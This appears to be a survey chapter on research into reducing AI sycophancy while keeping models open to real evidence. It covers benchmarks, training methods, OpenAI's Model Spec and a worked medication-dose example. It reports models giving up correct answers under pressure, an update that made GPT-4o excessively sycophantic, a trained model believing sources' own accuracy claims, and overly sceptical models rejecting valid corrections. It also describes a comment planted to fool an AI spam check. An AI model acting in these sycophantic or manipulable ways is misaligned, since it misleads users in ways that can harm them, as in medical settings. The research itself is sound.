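Yang and Yeung addressed this by writing the source's reliability into the training data and making the correct action depend on it. In their benchmark, a source contradicts the model and states its own reliability, *r*. Under the rule derived earlier for two possible answers, the model should switch if and only if *r* is greater than *p*, its credence in its own answer. That credence is about 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the item. A source with *r* = 0.75 should therefore change the model's answer when *p* is 0.7 but not when it is 0.8, so a model can't succeed by memorising which values of *r* to trust.

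The table compares ways of getting the same Qwen model to apply the rule.

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.64 |
| Stating the rule in the prompt | 0.72 |
| SFT on the correct responses | 0.50 |
| DPO | 0.84 |
| DPO, with "switch" and "keep" examples drawn from different items | 0.80 |
| IPO, another form of preference optimization | 0.86 |

Preference optimization worked and imitation didn't, even though both used the same correct responses. This may be because preference pairs also show the model the wrong action. DPO also raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.60 to 0.87. After DPO, the Qwen model avoided the trade-off in the previous table. With the kinds of source description used in training, it accepted every reliable source, rejected every uninformative one, and resisted bare pressure about 74% of the time.

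The trained model learned only an approximation of the rule. On items with a credence of 0.6, it began to switch when *r* reached about 0.75, averaged over three training runs. On items with a credence of 0.9, this threshold was about 0.89, so it rose by only 0.14 when it should have risen by 0.30. The model therefore kept its weaker answers too often. If its credence was 0.6 and a source that was right 70% of the time disagreed, it would usually keep its answer when it should have switched.

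The model also handled the numbers inconsistently. It was trained on decimals, and its accuracy was 0.81 when the prompt gave percentages instead. But accuracy fell to 0.43, worse than choosing at random whether to switch or keep an answer, when the prompt said that a source was "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases". Accuracy was 0.66 on values of *r* that hadn't appeared in training.

The most serious limit is that the trained model often accepted a source's claims about its own accuracy. Yang and Yeung gave the model an independent audit of a source's accuracy, followed by a conflicting claim from the source. The model followed the audit 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. A dishonest user could exploit this just by writing "I'm right 95% of the time". Training did reduce the effect of titles, as the model kept its answer 85% of the time against a senior expert whose stated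 accuracy was 50%, up from 44%. Yang and Yeung suggest adding training examples in which an audit contradicts a source's claim, but they haven't shown that this works.

### Rewarding a model for following its own probabilities

Most text comes without a reliability figure, but the two training methods in *BASIL* don't need one because they use the model's own estimate of how strong the evidence is. Atwell and colleagues train on the posterior calculated from the model's stated prior and likelihoods, so they need neither the correct answer nor human preferences. They used the same standard to measure the model's consistency.

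*BayesSFT* starts with the 600 cases in which the model's stated posterior came closest to the calculated one when the prompt contained no opinion. It then trains the model to give those posteriors whether the prompt contains no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's. *BayesDPO* trains the model on pairs of candidate posteriors, with the one closer to the calculated value labelled as better.

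Atwell and colleagues tried both methods on a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. Both significantly reduced the gap between the posteriors the model stated and the calculated ones. The effect on sycophancy is harder to interpret. The table shows how far an opinion shifted the model's log-odds when the researchers asked for each probability once.

| Version | Third party's opinion | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's | Total |
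|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

BayesSFT nearly eliminated the special treatment of users, partly by making the model follow third parties, whom it had previously ignored. When Atwell and colleagues averaged five answers to each question, BayesSFT raised the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO lowered it to 0.34.

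A model can also satisfy these targets and be wrong. Suppose it gives two negotiators a 0.5 chance of reaching a deal, and says a favourable horoscope has a probability of 0.9 if they will reach one and 0.1 if they won't. Its posterior after a favourable horoscope should then be 0.9, and both methods would reward it for saying so, although horoscopes tell us nothing about negotiations. Atwell and colleagues say explicitly that their standard is coherence, not correctness. Where they know the outcomes, they can adjust the model's priors to match how often such events happen and rescale its posteriors to fit. But this corrects only the priors, and the model would still treat the horoscope as strong evidence.

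The training targets are the same with or without the user's opinion, so the model also learns to give that opinion no weight, even when the negotiation is the user's own.

### Copying an ideal reasoner

Linlu Qiu and colleagues used a better-informed teacher, a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines the resulting models. In the task, an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each round, the assistant sees which flight the user preferred and has to work out what the user cares about.

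Qiu and colleagues trained one version of Google's Gemma 2 9B to predict the flight the user really preferred, and another to copy the ideal program's recommendations, which are often wrong in early rounds. On new cases, the model trained to copy the program agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on the true answers. The untrained model agreed with it about one time in three, close to what would be expected by chance.

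One possible explanation is that a correct answer can differ from a warranted one. Suppose the user first picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the shortest. Nobody could tell whether the user cares about price or time. If the next round forces a choice between the two, the true answer depends on a preference the assistant hasn't seen, while the program's recommendation depends only on what the assistant has seen. Training on true answers therefore sometimes penalises a model for responding sensibly to its evidence. Measuring agreement with the program favours the model trained to copy it, so the 15-point gap doesn't show how much better that model's recommendations were for users.

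Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned more than a pattern of answers. They estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, then altered that activity to represent a different belief. A model that uses its beliefs should change its recommendation when the new belief calls for it and otherwise keep it. The model trained on the program responded correctly 77% of the time, averaged equally over the two kinds of case, while the model trained on true answers did so 52% of the time, close to chance. The second model's beliefs still contained useful information, since feeding them into the exact calculation raised agreement with the program from 69% to 78%. The same step added only two points for the model trained on the program, so that model was already using most of what its internal activity represented.

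These models learned by supervised imitation, which had failed in Yang and Yeung's experiment. Imitation can evidently teach some kinds of updating, so that failure may be specific to their task or training recipe. The flight task also never requires the assistant to judge whether a source is lying or mistaken, because the user in the training data always chooses the flight that suits them best.

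### Making popular opinion worthless

A developer can also teach a model to ignore a kind of cue by making that cue useless during training. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a claim about popular opinion, such as "90% of people choose B", to two-option exam questions. The claim named the right answer half the time, so following it was no better than guessing.

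They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Apart from a bonus for showing its reasoning in the required format, the rewards were:

| What the cue names | Reward for the right answer | Reward for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 1 | −γ₂ |
| The wrong answer | 1 + γ₁ | −γ₁ |

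Here γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numbers that the developers choose. Wang and colleagues argue that the best strategy under these rewards is to ignore the cue. For a model that is unsure of the answer, this is exactly true only if γ₂ is twice γ₁. The reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one by 1 + γ₂ when the cue is right and by 1 + 2γ₁ when it is wrong. If both numbers were 0.5, those differences would be 1.5 and 2, and an unsure model would do best to lean slightly against the cue, choosing the option it names only if the model's credence in that option is above 2/3.5, or about 0.57.

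The trained model didn't become contrary. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on subjects that weren't in its training data. The training used only claims about popular opinion, so the other two kinds of text were new to the model.

| Added text | Favours the right answer, before → after | Favours the wrong answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Popular opinion | 83.8% → 91.9% | 70.1% → 83.3% |
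| An authority | 82.5% → 87.9% | 73.1% → 75.6% |
| A distraction | 78.8% → 77.5% | 45.9% → 85.0% |

Accuracy with no added text also rose, from 77.0% to 84.4%, so part of the improvement comes from generally better answers. The balance between right and wrong cues in training was important. When every cue in training was wrong, the model learned to avoid whatever the crowd favoured. The share of cases where it kept its original choice rose from 64% to 84% under misleading cues, but fell from 90% to 71% under correct ones.

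The training method also changed how the models reasoned. Wang and colleagues read 50 samples of reasoning from each version. After SFT, 89% contained statements about thinking independently, but only 12% included any check of the answer. After reinforcement learning, 91% included a check. A model that reasons its way to an answer can still accept a good argument, which is probably not true of a model that has only learned to say it thinks independently.

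But the model has learned to give popular opinion no weight, which is right for invented polls even though many real polls are useful evidence. If 90% of a town's residents say that a bridge is closed, it probably is. Wang and colleagues report one test in which the trained model didn't reject a legitimate authority, and they list excessive scepticism as a risk that needs wider testing.

### Resisting a senior doctor

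Clinical conversations are a harder test, because a doctor's objection can sound like evidence. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents Med-Stress, a test in which a model gives a correct diagnosis or answer and then faces three increasingly forceful objections. These express routine doubt, invoke the hospital's chief of medicine, offer a plausible but false physiological argument, or suggest that the wrong answer is safer for the patient. GPT-4o abandoned 16% of its correct answers under routine doubt and 96% under pressure from the chief of medicine.

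Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on conversations in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, defended correct answers with medical reasons. This raised the share of correct answers that Llama kept through all three objections from 1.6% to 99.8%. Training on DeepSeek's reasoning without the objections raised it to only 6.4%, so good medical reasoning was not enough by itself.

They also gave the model valid clinical evidence when its first answer was wrong. They compared their method with balanced persuasion training and with DuET-PD, which comes from research on resisting misleading persuasion while accepting corrections.

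| Method | Right answers kept under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by evidence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 11.2% | 98.0% | 35.7% |
| Balanced persuasion training | 61.4% | 78.4% | 68.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning | 99.8% | 59.7% | 90.0% |

The firmest model rejected two in five valid corrections but still has the best combined score, mainly because about three quarters of its first answers were right and should have been kept. At the rates in the table, it would stay ahead of balanced persuasion training as long as more than about a third of first answers were right. A hospital might still prefer the model that accepts more corrections, if a missed correction does more harm than an unnecessary change. Balanced data also don't guarantee balanced behaviour, since the mixture that raised both abilities in trivia debates produced a model that gave up nearly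 40% of its right answers under clinical pressure.

The training examples don't teach the model when a senior doctor deserves to be believed. Xiao and colleagues treat the chief of medicine's disagreement as pressure without evidence, but a real chief of medicine is right more often than most people about a diagnosis. A model that can't judge the medical reasons for itself needs that information, though one that can may not.

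### Correcting the answer while the model runs

Developers can also leave the model's weights alone and intervene when it answers. In an earlier paper, *Resist and Update* (July 2026), Yang and Yeung do this by running the model twice.

1. They make a copy of the prompt that keeps the evidence but leaves out the pressure.
2. They run the model on this copy and record its activity in a few late layers, just before it answers. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, these are layers 24 to 27 of 28.
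3. They run it on the original prompt and replace its activity in those layers with the recorded activity.

On artificial items like those in their later paper, the untouched model resisted pressure 28% of the time and updated correctly on evidence 88% of the time. With the replacement, it did both in all 300 test cases. A model fine-tuned only to resist pressure did so every time, even when the pressure used new wording, but it updated on evidence 1% of the time.

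The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the second prompt has already had the pressure removed. Whoever writes that prompt must do the difficult part, deciding what is pressure and what is evidence, and could then just use the model's answer to it. Yang and Yeung therefore present the result as an upper limit, and as evidence about where in the model the answer forms, rather than as a finished product. They also trained a small added component to make the correction without a second prompt. In a test of 50 cases, it resisted pressure 73% of the time and updated 97% of the time.

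The two-run method also worked on ordinary exam questions. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had given in to insistent users 58% to 90% of the time, and the method stopped all of these reversals. It also made the models more likely to accept a good correction when they were wrong and the user was pushing a different wrong answer. Qwen followed the correction 84% of the time, up from 62%, while Mistral rose from 57% to 68% and Llama from 73% to 87%. About a third of the corrections were worked solutions, and the rest only asserted the answer. In these tests, the user's claim was a separate piece of text that the experimenters could delete, but a real message such as "I'm a nurse, and that dose would kill a child" contains pressure and evidence in the same words.

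### What tells the model that a source deserves weight?

The methods differ most in where the model learns how much weight to give a message. The table also lists the most natural text researchers have tested each method on.

| Method | What determines the weight | Most natural test |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced persuasion training (Stengel-Eskin and colleagues) | How plausible the model finds each answer | Debates between models; scripted clinical pressure |
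| Threshold training (Yang and Yeung) | The reliability that the source states | None; artificial items only |
| BayesSFT and BayesDPO (Atwell and colleagues) | The model's own stated likelihoods; opinions count for nothing | Real dialogues and short stories, with one-line opinions added |
| Copying an ideal program (Tsvilodub and colleagues) | How well each possible preference explains the user's choices | Simulated flight bookings |
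| Cues that are right half the time (Wang and colleagues) | The model's reasoning; the cue counts for nothing | Exam questions with template cues |
| Reasoned resistance (Xiao and colleagues) | Medical reasons, as a stronger model gives them | Exam cases with scripted objections |
| Replacing internal activity (Yang and Yeung) | Whoever removes the pressure from the prompt | Exam questions with constructed corrections |

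Only threshold training teaches a model to weigh sources differently when they make the same claim in the same way, and it relies on a number given in the prompt. The methods with more natural tests depend on the model's ability to judge the answer or the argument, so they don't help with claims the model can't check.

To close this gap, developers would need ordinary text from sources whose reliability they know but don't state in the prompt. They might find it in support conversations where a later test showed who was right, or in forum threads that ended with a confirmed solution. They could then choose the preferred response based on what the source's record justified, rather than on whether the source happened to be right that time. The training set would also need to include confident impostors and unimpressive experts. Without them, a model could learn to trust whatever sounds methodical,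 a habit that Pradhan and Goley exposed with their impossible statistics.

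## How could the standard be written into rules for an AI system?

Developers write down how an assistant should behave so that the people who train, test and use it can work from the same standard. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec for this purpose, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. A rule about changing answers has to be definite enough to test, and it has to allow for the same words being pressure in one conversation and evidence in another.

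### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI revises the Model Spec every few months. The table summarises the version OpenAI (2025) published on October 27, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates, including an August 18, 2026 clarification of how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which the table does not reflect.

| Subject | What the assistant should do | Level | What is left to judgement |
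|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Give the same facts however the user phrases the question | User | Which parts of a message are phrasing and which are evidence |
| Uncertainty | Express it when it would, or should, affect what the user does | Guideline | How sure is sure enough |
| Missing information | Weigh the cost of a wrong guess against the bother of asking | Guideline | Both costs |
| Documents and tool results | Treat instructions in them as information, unless someone with authority says otherwise | Root | How far to believe the information |
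| Arguments against higher-level rules | Don't let them change how it interprets those rules | Root | Whether a user is disputing a rule or supplying a fact that decides if it applies |

The levels determine who can change a rule. Nobody can override a root rule during a conversation. Users and developers can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction, and the context alone can override a guideline. A user can therefore switch off the rule against sycophancy, but not the one about untrusted documents.

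On sycophancy, OpenAI says the assistant "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". The word "solely" allows a change for any better reason without listing the reasons. Two examples show roughly what OpenAI means. In both, the user thinks the Earth is flat and the assistant disagrees, but only the first user gives it something to discuss. When that user says that the horizon looks flat, the assistant explains why it would look flat on a large sphere. When the second user only insists, the assistant notes that the scientific consensus disagrees and drops the subject.

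The rule on documents covers whether the assistant should follow instructions in them, not whether it should believe their claims. The assistant shouldn't forward the user's emails if a web page contains an instruction to do so, but the rule doesn't help it decide whether the page's figure for rice production is right. OpenAI gives a borderline example in which a developer asks whether a blog comment is spam. The comment promotes a cryptocurrency and assures any language model reading it that it is "definitely not spam". The correct answer is that it is spam. Because the assurance is a claim rather than an order, the assistant has to reject it as evidence. The assurance should instead count as evidence of spam, since people writing ordinary comments rarely address language models.

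OpenAI is firmest about persuasive arguments. It tells the assistant to resist commands, moral appeals and logical arguments about how a higher-level rule applies to what the assistant is doing. This firmness is a policy, like the bank's rule about calling customers back, but it still allows discussion. In one example, a user asks why the assistant won't write erotica. In the approved reply, the assistant explains the policy and mentions that OpenAI was considering a change. In the reply marked as a violation, it concedes that the user has "made a really good case" and starts writing.

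OpenAI gives less guidance on claims about who the user is. The closest example is a man who describes himself as a 41-year-old father and asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant should offer general arguments but not tailor them to him. Otherwise, anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be its target. The assistant doesn't have to doubt the man's description of himself, only avoid doing something that would be harmful if it were false.

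OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine when to hedge. If the outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the assistant scores best on average by answering plainly whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the ranking stays the same but a confident wrong answer scores −10, it should answer plainly only above about 92%, and hedge between 50% and 92%. OpenAI does ask for more caution when the stakes are high, which amounts to lowering the last score. It also tells the assistant to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, so in practice the assistant has to express a fall in confidence from 80% to 60% with words such as "I think".

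Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models keep to their developers' specifications, cites OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively sycophantic even though the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Guo and Wolfe (2026), who released OpenAI's test suite for the Spec in March, describe the Spec as "a north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its models.

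### Three forms a rule can take

A developer could list influences that should make no difference to an answer, such as the user's tone, how often they repeat themselves, or their stated opinion. OpenAI's sentence about phrasing is a rule of this kind. Anyone can easily test such a rule by sending two versions of a question and comparing the replies. The rule is also hard to object to, and the model can follow it without estimating anyone's reliability. It is almost exactly right for public facts that a user is unlikely to know better than the assistant.

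A list of influences to ignore fails when one of them carries information, as a user's confidence can. A parent who writes "I'm certain my daughter is allergic to penicillin" has given stronger evidence than one who writes "I have a feeling she might be", and an assistant that treated the two alike would ignore its best source. A longer list also tends to change how the assistant responds to things that aren't on it. In the experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, prompts that warned models only about the user also made them less likely to follow reliable sources.

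The second form is a threshold, under which the system changes its answer if the evidence is strong enough and the source is reliable enough. With two possible answers, this is the earlier rule that the system should switch if and only if *r* is greater than *p*. A developer can adjust the threshold for how serious each kind of mistake is. No other form gets as many decisions right when the numbers are accurate. It holds every source to the same standard, and an auditor can check afterwards whether the system applied it. It especially suits software tools, because developers can measure how often a tool is right.

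But a track record describes past cases, and the present one may be different. Suppose a tool has returned the correct share price 99% of the time, but its feed froze this morning and it has given the same price ever since. A system following the threshold would still trust the tool, even though a glance at the timestamps would show that the price is out of date. In conversations, the reliability figures often come from the person who wants to be believed, and the model that Yang and Yeung trained on stated reliabilities usually accepted a source's own claim over an independent audit. Putting the threshold in the prompt helped the untrained model only a little, so developers can't rely on that alone.

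The third form is a general standard, such as "change your answer when the new information justifies it, and not otherwise". Only this form can cover situations nobody foresaw. It would let the assistant believe the parent and notice the frozen feed. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* defends this kind of standard for judging models, because a test based on how the answer turned out would blame a model for "information it could not have used".

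A general standard depends on the judgement of the model applying it, which can be poor. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gave an analyst's impossible statistics almost the same weight as valid ones. The standard is also hard to enforce. If an assistant gives way to a clever argument and says the argument justified changing its answer, an outsider has to settle the original question to show that the assistant broke the rule.

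The three forms have different weaknesses, so a sensible document would use all of them, as OpenAI's partly does. Lists suit influences that are nearly worthless as evidence and easy to fake, such as repetition. Thresholds suit sources with a measured record, provided the system also looks for signs that the record no longer applies. The general standard can handle most other factual disputes. Where a mistake can't be undone and the system can't check the argument, developers need a fixed limit on what the system does, though not necessarily on what it believes.

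### Responses other than keeping or switching

All three forms are easier to satisfy when the assistant has more than two options. It can keep its answer but express less confidence. It can check the claim by running a calculation or opening a source. It can ask the user for clarification, which may reveal that the two of them were answering different questions. It can also say what would change its mind, such as "if the label gives another figure, go by the label". This tells the user what to look for and makes it harder for the assistant to dismiss the label later, or to treat both possible results as support for its answer, as the accusers in the witch trials did.

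OpenAI suggests that the assistant first look for missing information in the context or in trusted sources, and question the user only if it is still unsure. When a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, OpenAI's approved reply is to ask for the name on the label. Guessing that it is ibuprofen and simply refusing to answer both count as violations.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, turned the choice into a formula for household robots. Their rule is called GAVA, for Grounded Advice Verification and Arbitration. When a person corrects the robot, for example about where an object is, GAVA chooses between accepting the correction, rejecting it, inspecting the place and asking the person. It picks the response with the lowest expected loss. Let π be the probability that the correction is true. Then:

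loss from accepting = (1 − π) × cost of accepting a false correction

loss from rejecting = π × cost of rejecting a true one

Let *F* be the smaller of these two. Asking costs something, may get no clear reply, and may get a wrong one. If a reply settles the matter with probability γ, and such a reply is right with probability η, then:

loss from asking = cost of asking + (1 − γ) × *F* + γ × (1 − η) × *W*

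Here *W* is the average loss from making the wrong decision. If an inspection always settles the matter, the only loss is the effort it takes.

In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a robot has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the user says that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot has no idea whether this is true, so π is 0.5. If either mistake has a loss of 1, accepting and rejecting the correction both have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking a perfectly reliable user has a loss of 0.25 and looking has a loss of 0.10, so the robot looks. The cabinet is closed, so the robot opens it, finds only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the correction. If it had been 95% sure that the user was right, accepting would have had an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than the loss from looking, so it should have accepted without looking.

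In GAVA, failing to find an object counts as evidence that it is absent only after a complete inspection of the place where it is said to be. Until then, the claim that the object is there is treated as unknown rather than false. ChatGPT broke this principle when it denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured.

Cheng and colleagues tested the rule in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks. In each of 162 starting situations, they gave the robot a true correction and a matching false one, each in neutral, doubtful and authoritative wordings. GAVA and a robot that always inspected both judged every correction correctly. Always accepting and always rejecting were each right half the time. The perfect score mainly shows that the robot could verify these corrections by looking, for example inside a cabinet.

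It is harder to tell whether a robot can save effort by checking selectively. To test this, Cheng and colleagues gave GAVA a better starting estimate of π, based on where objects had been in the simulation's training games. They counted each action as 1 unit and each wrong decision as 6, added a penalty for any questions, and compared the totals in 308 runs.

| GAVA with the better estimate, compared with | Difference in average cost | 95% interval |
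|---|---|---|
| Always inspecting | −0.58 | −0.77 to −0.32 |
| GAVA with π fixed at 0.5 | −0.52 | −0.71 to −0.25 |
| The same estimate, accepting or rejecting only | −0.64 | −1.28 to −0.17 |
| The same estimate, with asking but no inspecting | −0.21 | −0.63 to 0.22 |

Checking selectively took fewer resources than checking constantly and was safer than not checking at all. GAVA made 4 wrong decisions, while the version that could only accept or reject made 32. The last row is inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot that can already ask people good questions gains anything by also checking things itself.

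In another test, the simulated users sometimes gave wrong replies. GAVA made no wrong decisions when it was given the users' reliability, but 7.6% of its decisions were wrong when it was set to treat every reply as correct.

The setting favored the rule. Looking was easy and always conclusive, the users were simulated, and every method finished every task because a misled robot could search elsewhere. GAVA also received each correction as a bare statement about an object and a place, so an authoritative tone could not influence it. The design therefore excluded certain influences from the start and applied a threshold to what remained. An assistant reading ordinary messages has to separate the claim from the tone itself.

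### A pharmacist disputes a dose

Suppose a user caring for a relative asks an assistant for the highest safe daily dose of a medicine, and it says 20 mg. The user replies, "I'm a pharmacist, and it's 40." The numbers are invented, and we assume that one of them is right.

Suppose the assistant's credence in 20 mg is 0.85, and 70% of the people who describe themselves this way are pharmacists. A pharmacist is right in 95% of such disputes and anyone else in 50%, so the user's overall reliability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.815. By the formula for two answers, the assistant's credence in 20 mg should fall to 0.56. If a hospital sign-in system had confirmed the user's credential, the credence should instead fall to 0.23.

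The right advice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that advising 40 mg when the limit is 20 does 100 units of harm, and advising 20 mg when the limit is 40 does 10, because the patient is undertreated for a while. The table gives the expected harm of each piece of advice.

| Situation | Credence in 20 mg | Harm from advising 40 mg | Harm from advising 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
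| Before the objection | 0.85 | 85 | 1.5 |
| Credential unverified | 0.56 | 56 | 4.4 |
| Credential verified | 0.23 | 23 | 7.7 |

If a verified pharmacist says 40 mg, the assistant should believe that 40 mg is probably right but still not recommend it. Given the harms assumed here, it should advise the higher dose only when it thinks the probability that 20 mg is right is below 1/11, or about 9%. It can say that the pharmacist is probably right, and that nobody should go above 20 mg until someone has checked the label.

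Checking the label is the best response if it takes little time or effort. Before the objection, a conclusive check was worth up to 1.5 units, which is the harm the assistant could expect from its best advice. That value rises to 4.4 units after the unverified objection and 7.7 after the verified one. A more credible objector therefore makes checking more worthwhile here.

Who proposes the higher dose also matters. If the assistant had said 40 mg with the same confidence and the unverified pharmacist had said 20 mg, the assistant's credence in 40 mg would also fall to 0.56. But advising 40 mg would have an expected harm of 44, compared with 5.6 for advising 20 mg. The assistant should therefore recommend 20 mg for now, even though it still thinks 40 mg is slightly more likely to be right. If the original exchange, in which the assistant said 20 mg, were about a quiz question and both mistakes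 were equally harmful, the assistant should give the answer it thinks more probable. That would be 20 mg if the pharmacist is unverified and 40 mg if the pharmacist is verified.

Asking the user a question may settle the matter faster than this arithmetic. Both figures could be correct, one for healthy adults and the other for patients with weak kidneys, so the assistant should ask who the medicine is for. It should also ask which reference gives 40 mg. Proof that the user is a pharmacist would help less, because once the assistant can read the reference, it hardly matters who pointed to it.

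OpenAI's rules support most of this response. They give a wrong medication dose as an example of an error that can do harm, and call for uncertainty to be stated more explicitly when the stakes are high. They don't specify how much weight to give the word "pharmacist".

### How much deference, and who decides?

The example suggests that an unverified credential should change the assistant's belief by an amount that depends on how often such claims are true, and that the harm a false claim could cause should limit how the assistant acts on it. This position falls between two others. One gives the credential no weight because anyone can type it. Xiao and colleagues took a similar approach when they trained their medical model to treat a chief of medicine's disagreement as pressure. The other holds that most people who mention their profession are telling the truth, so an assistant that ignores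 them will be wrong more often and will insult the users best able to correct it.

That first quantity changes with how assistants behave. If claiming to be a pharmacist reliably changes the answer, more people will make that claim. Suppose the share of them who are pharmacists drops from 70% to 40%. The same message should then lower the assistant's credence only to 0.73 instead of 0.56. Developers would have to keep measuring the share, because a rule that was right when they wrote it could give the claim too much weight once people had learned about the rule.

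People also disagree about who should set the standard. OpenAI gives its own rules priority, followed by the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and then those of users. There are good reasons to let a hospital tell its assistant to defer to verified staff, since the hospital knows more about them than OpenAI does. It is harder to justify letting a user switch off disagreement altogether when someone else, such as the relative taking the medicine, would bear the consequences.

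The public could also help write the rules. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules, and it changed some wording that September after gathering more public input. Such exercises are well suited to questions of value, such as how much undertreatment is worth risking to prevent an overdose, but they can't establish how often pharmacists are right, which someone has to measure. Outsiders also need to know which rules are in force. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog post about an earlier version, argues that companies should also publish the rules for the models they use internally, since a reassuring public document means little if more powerful models inside the company follow a different one.
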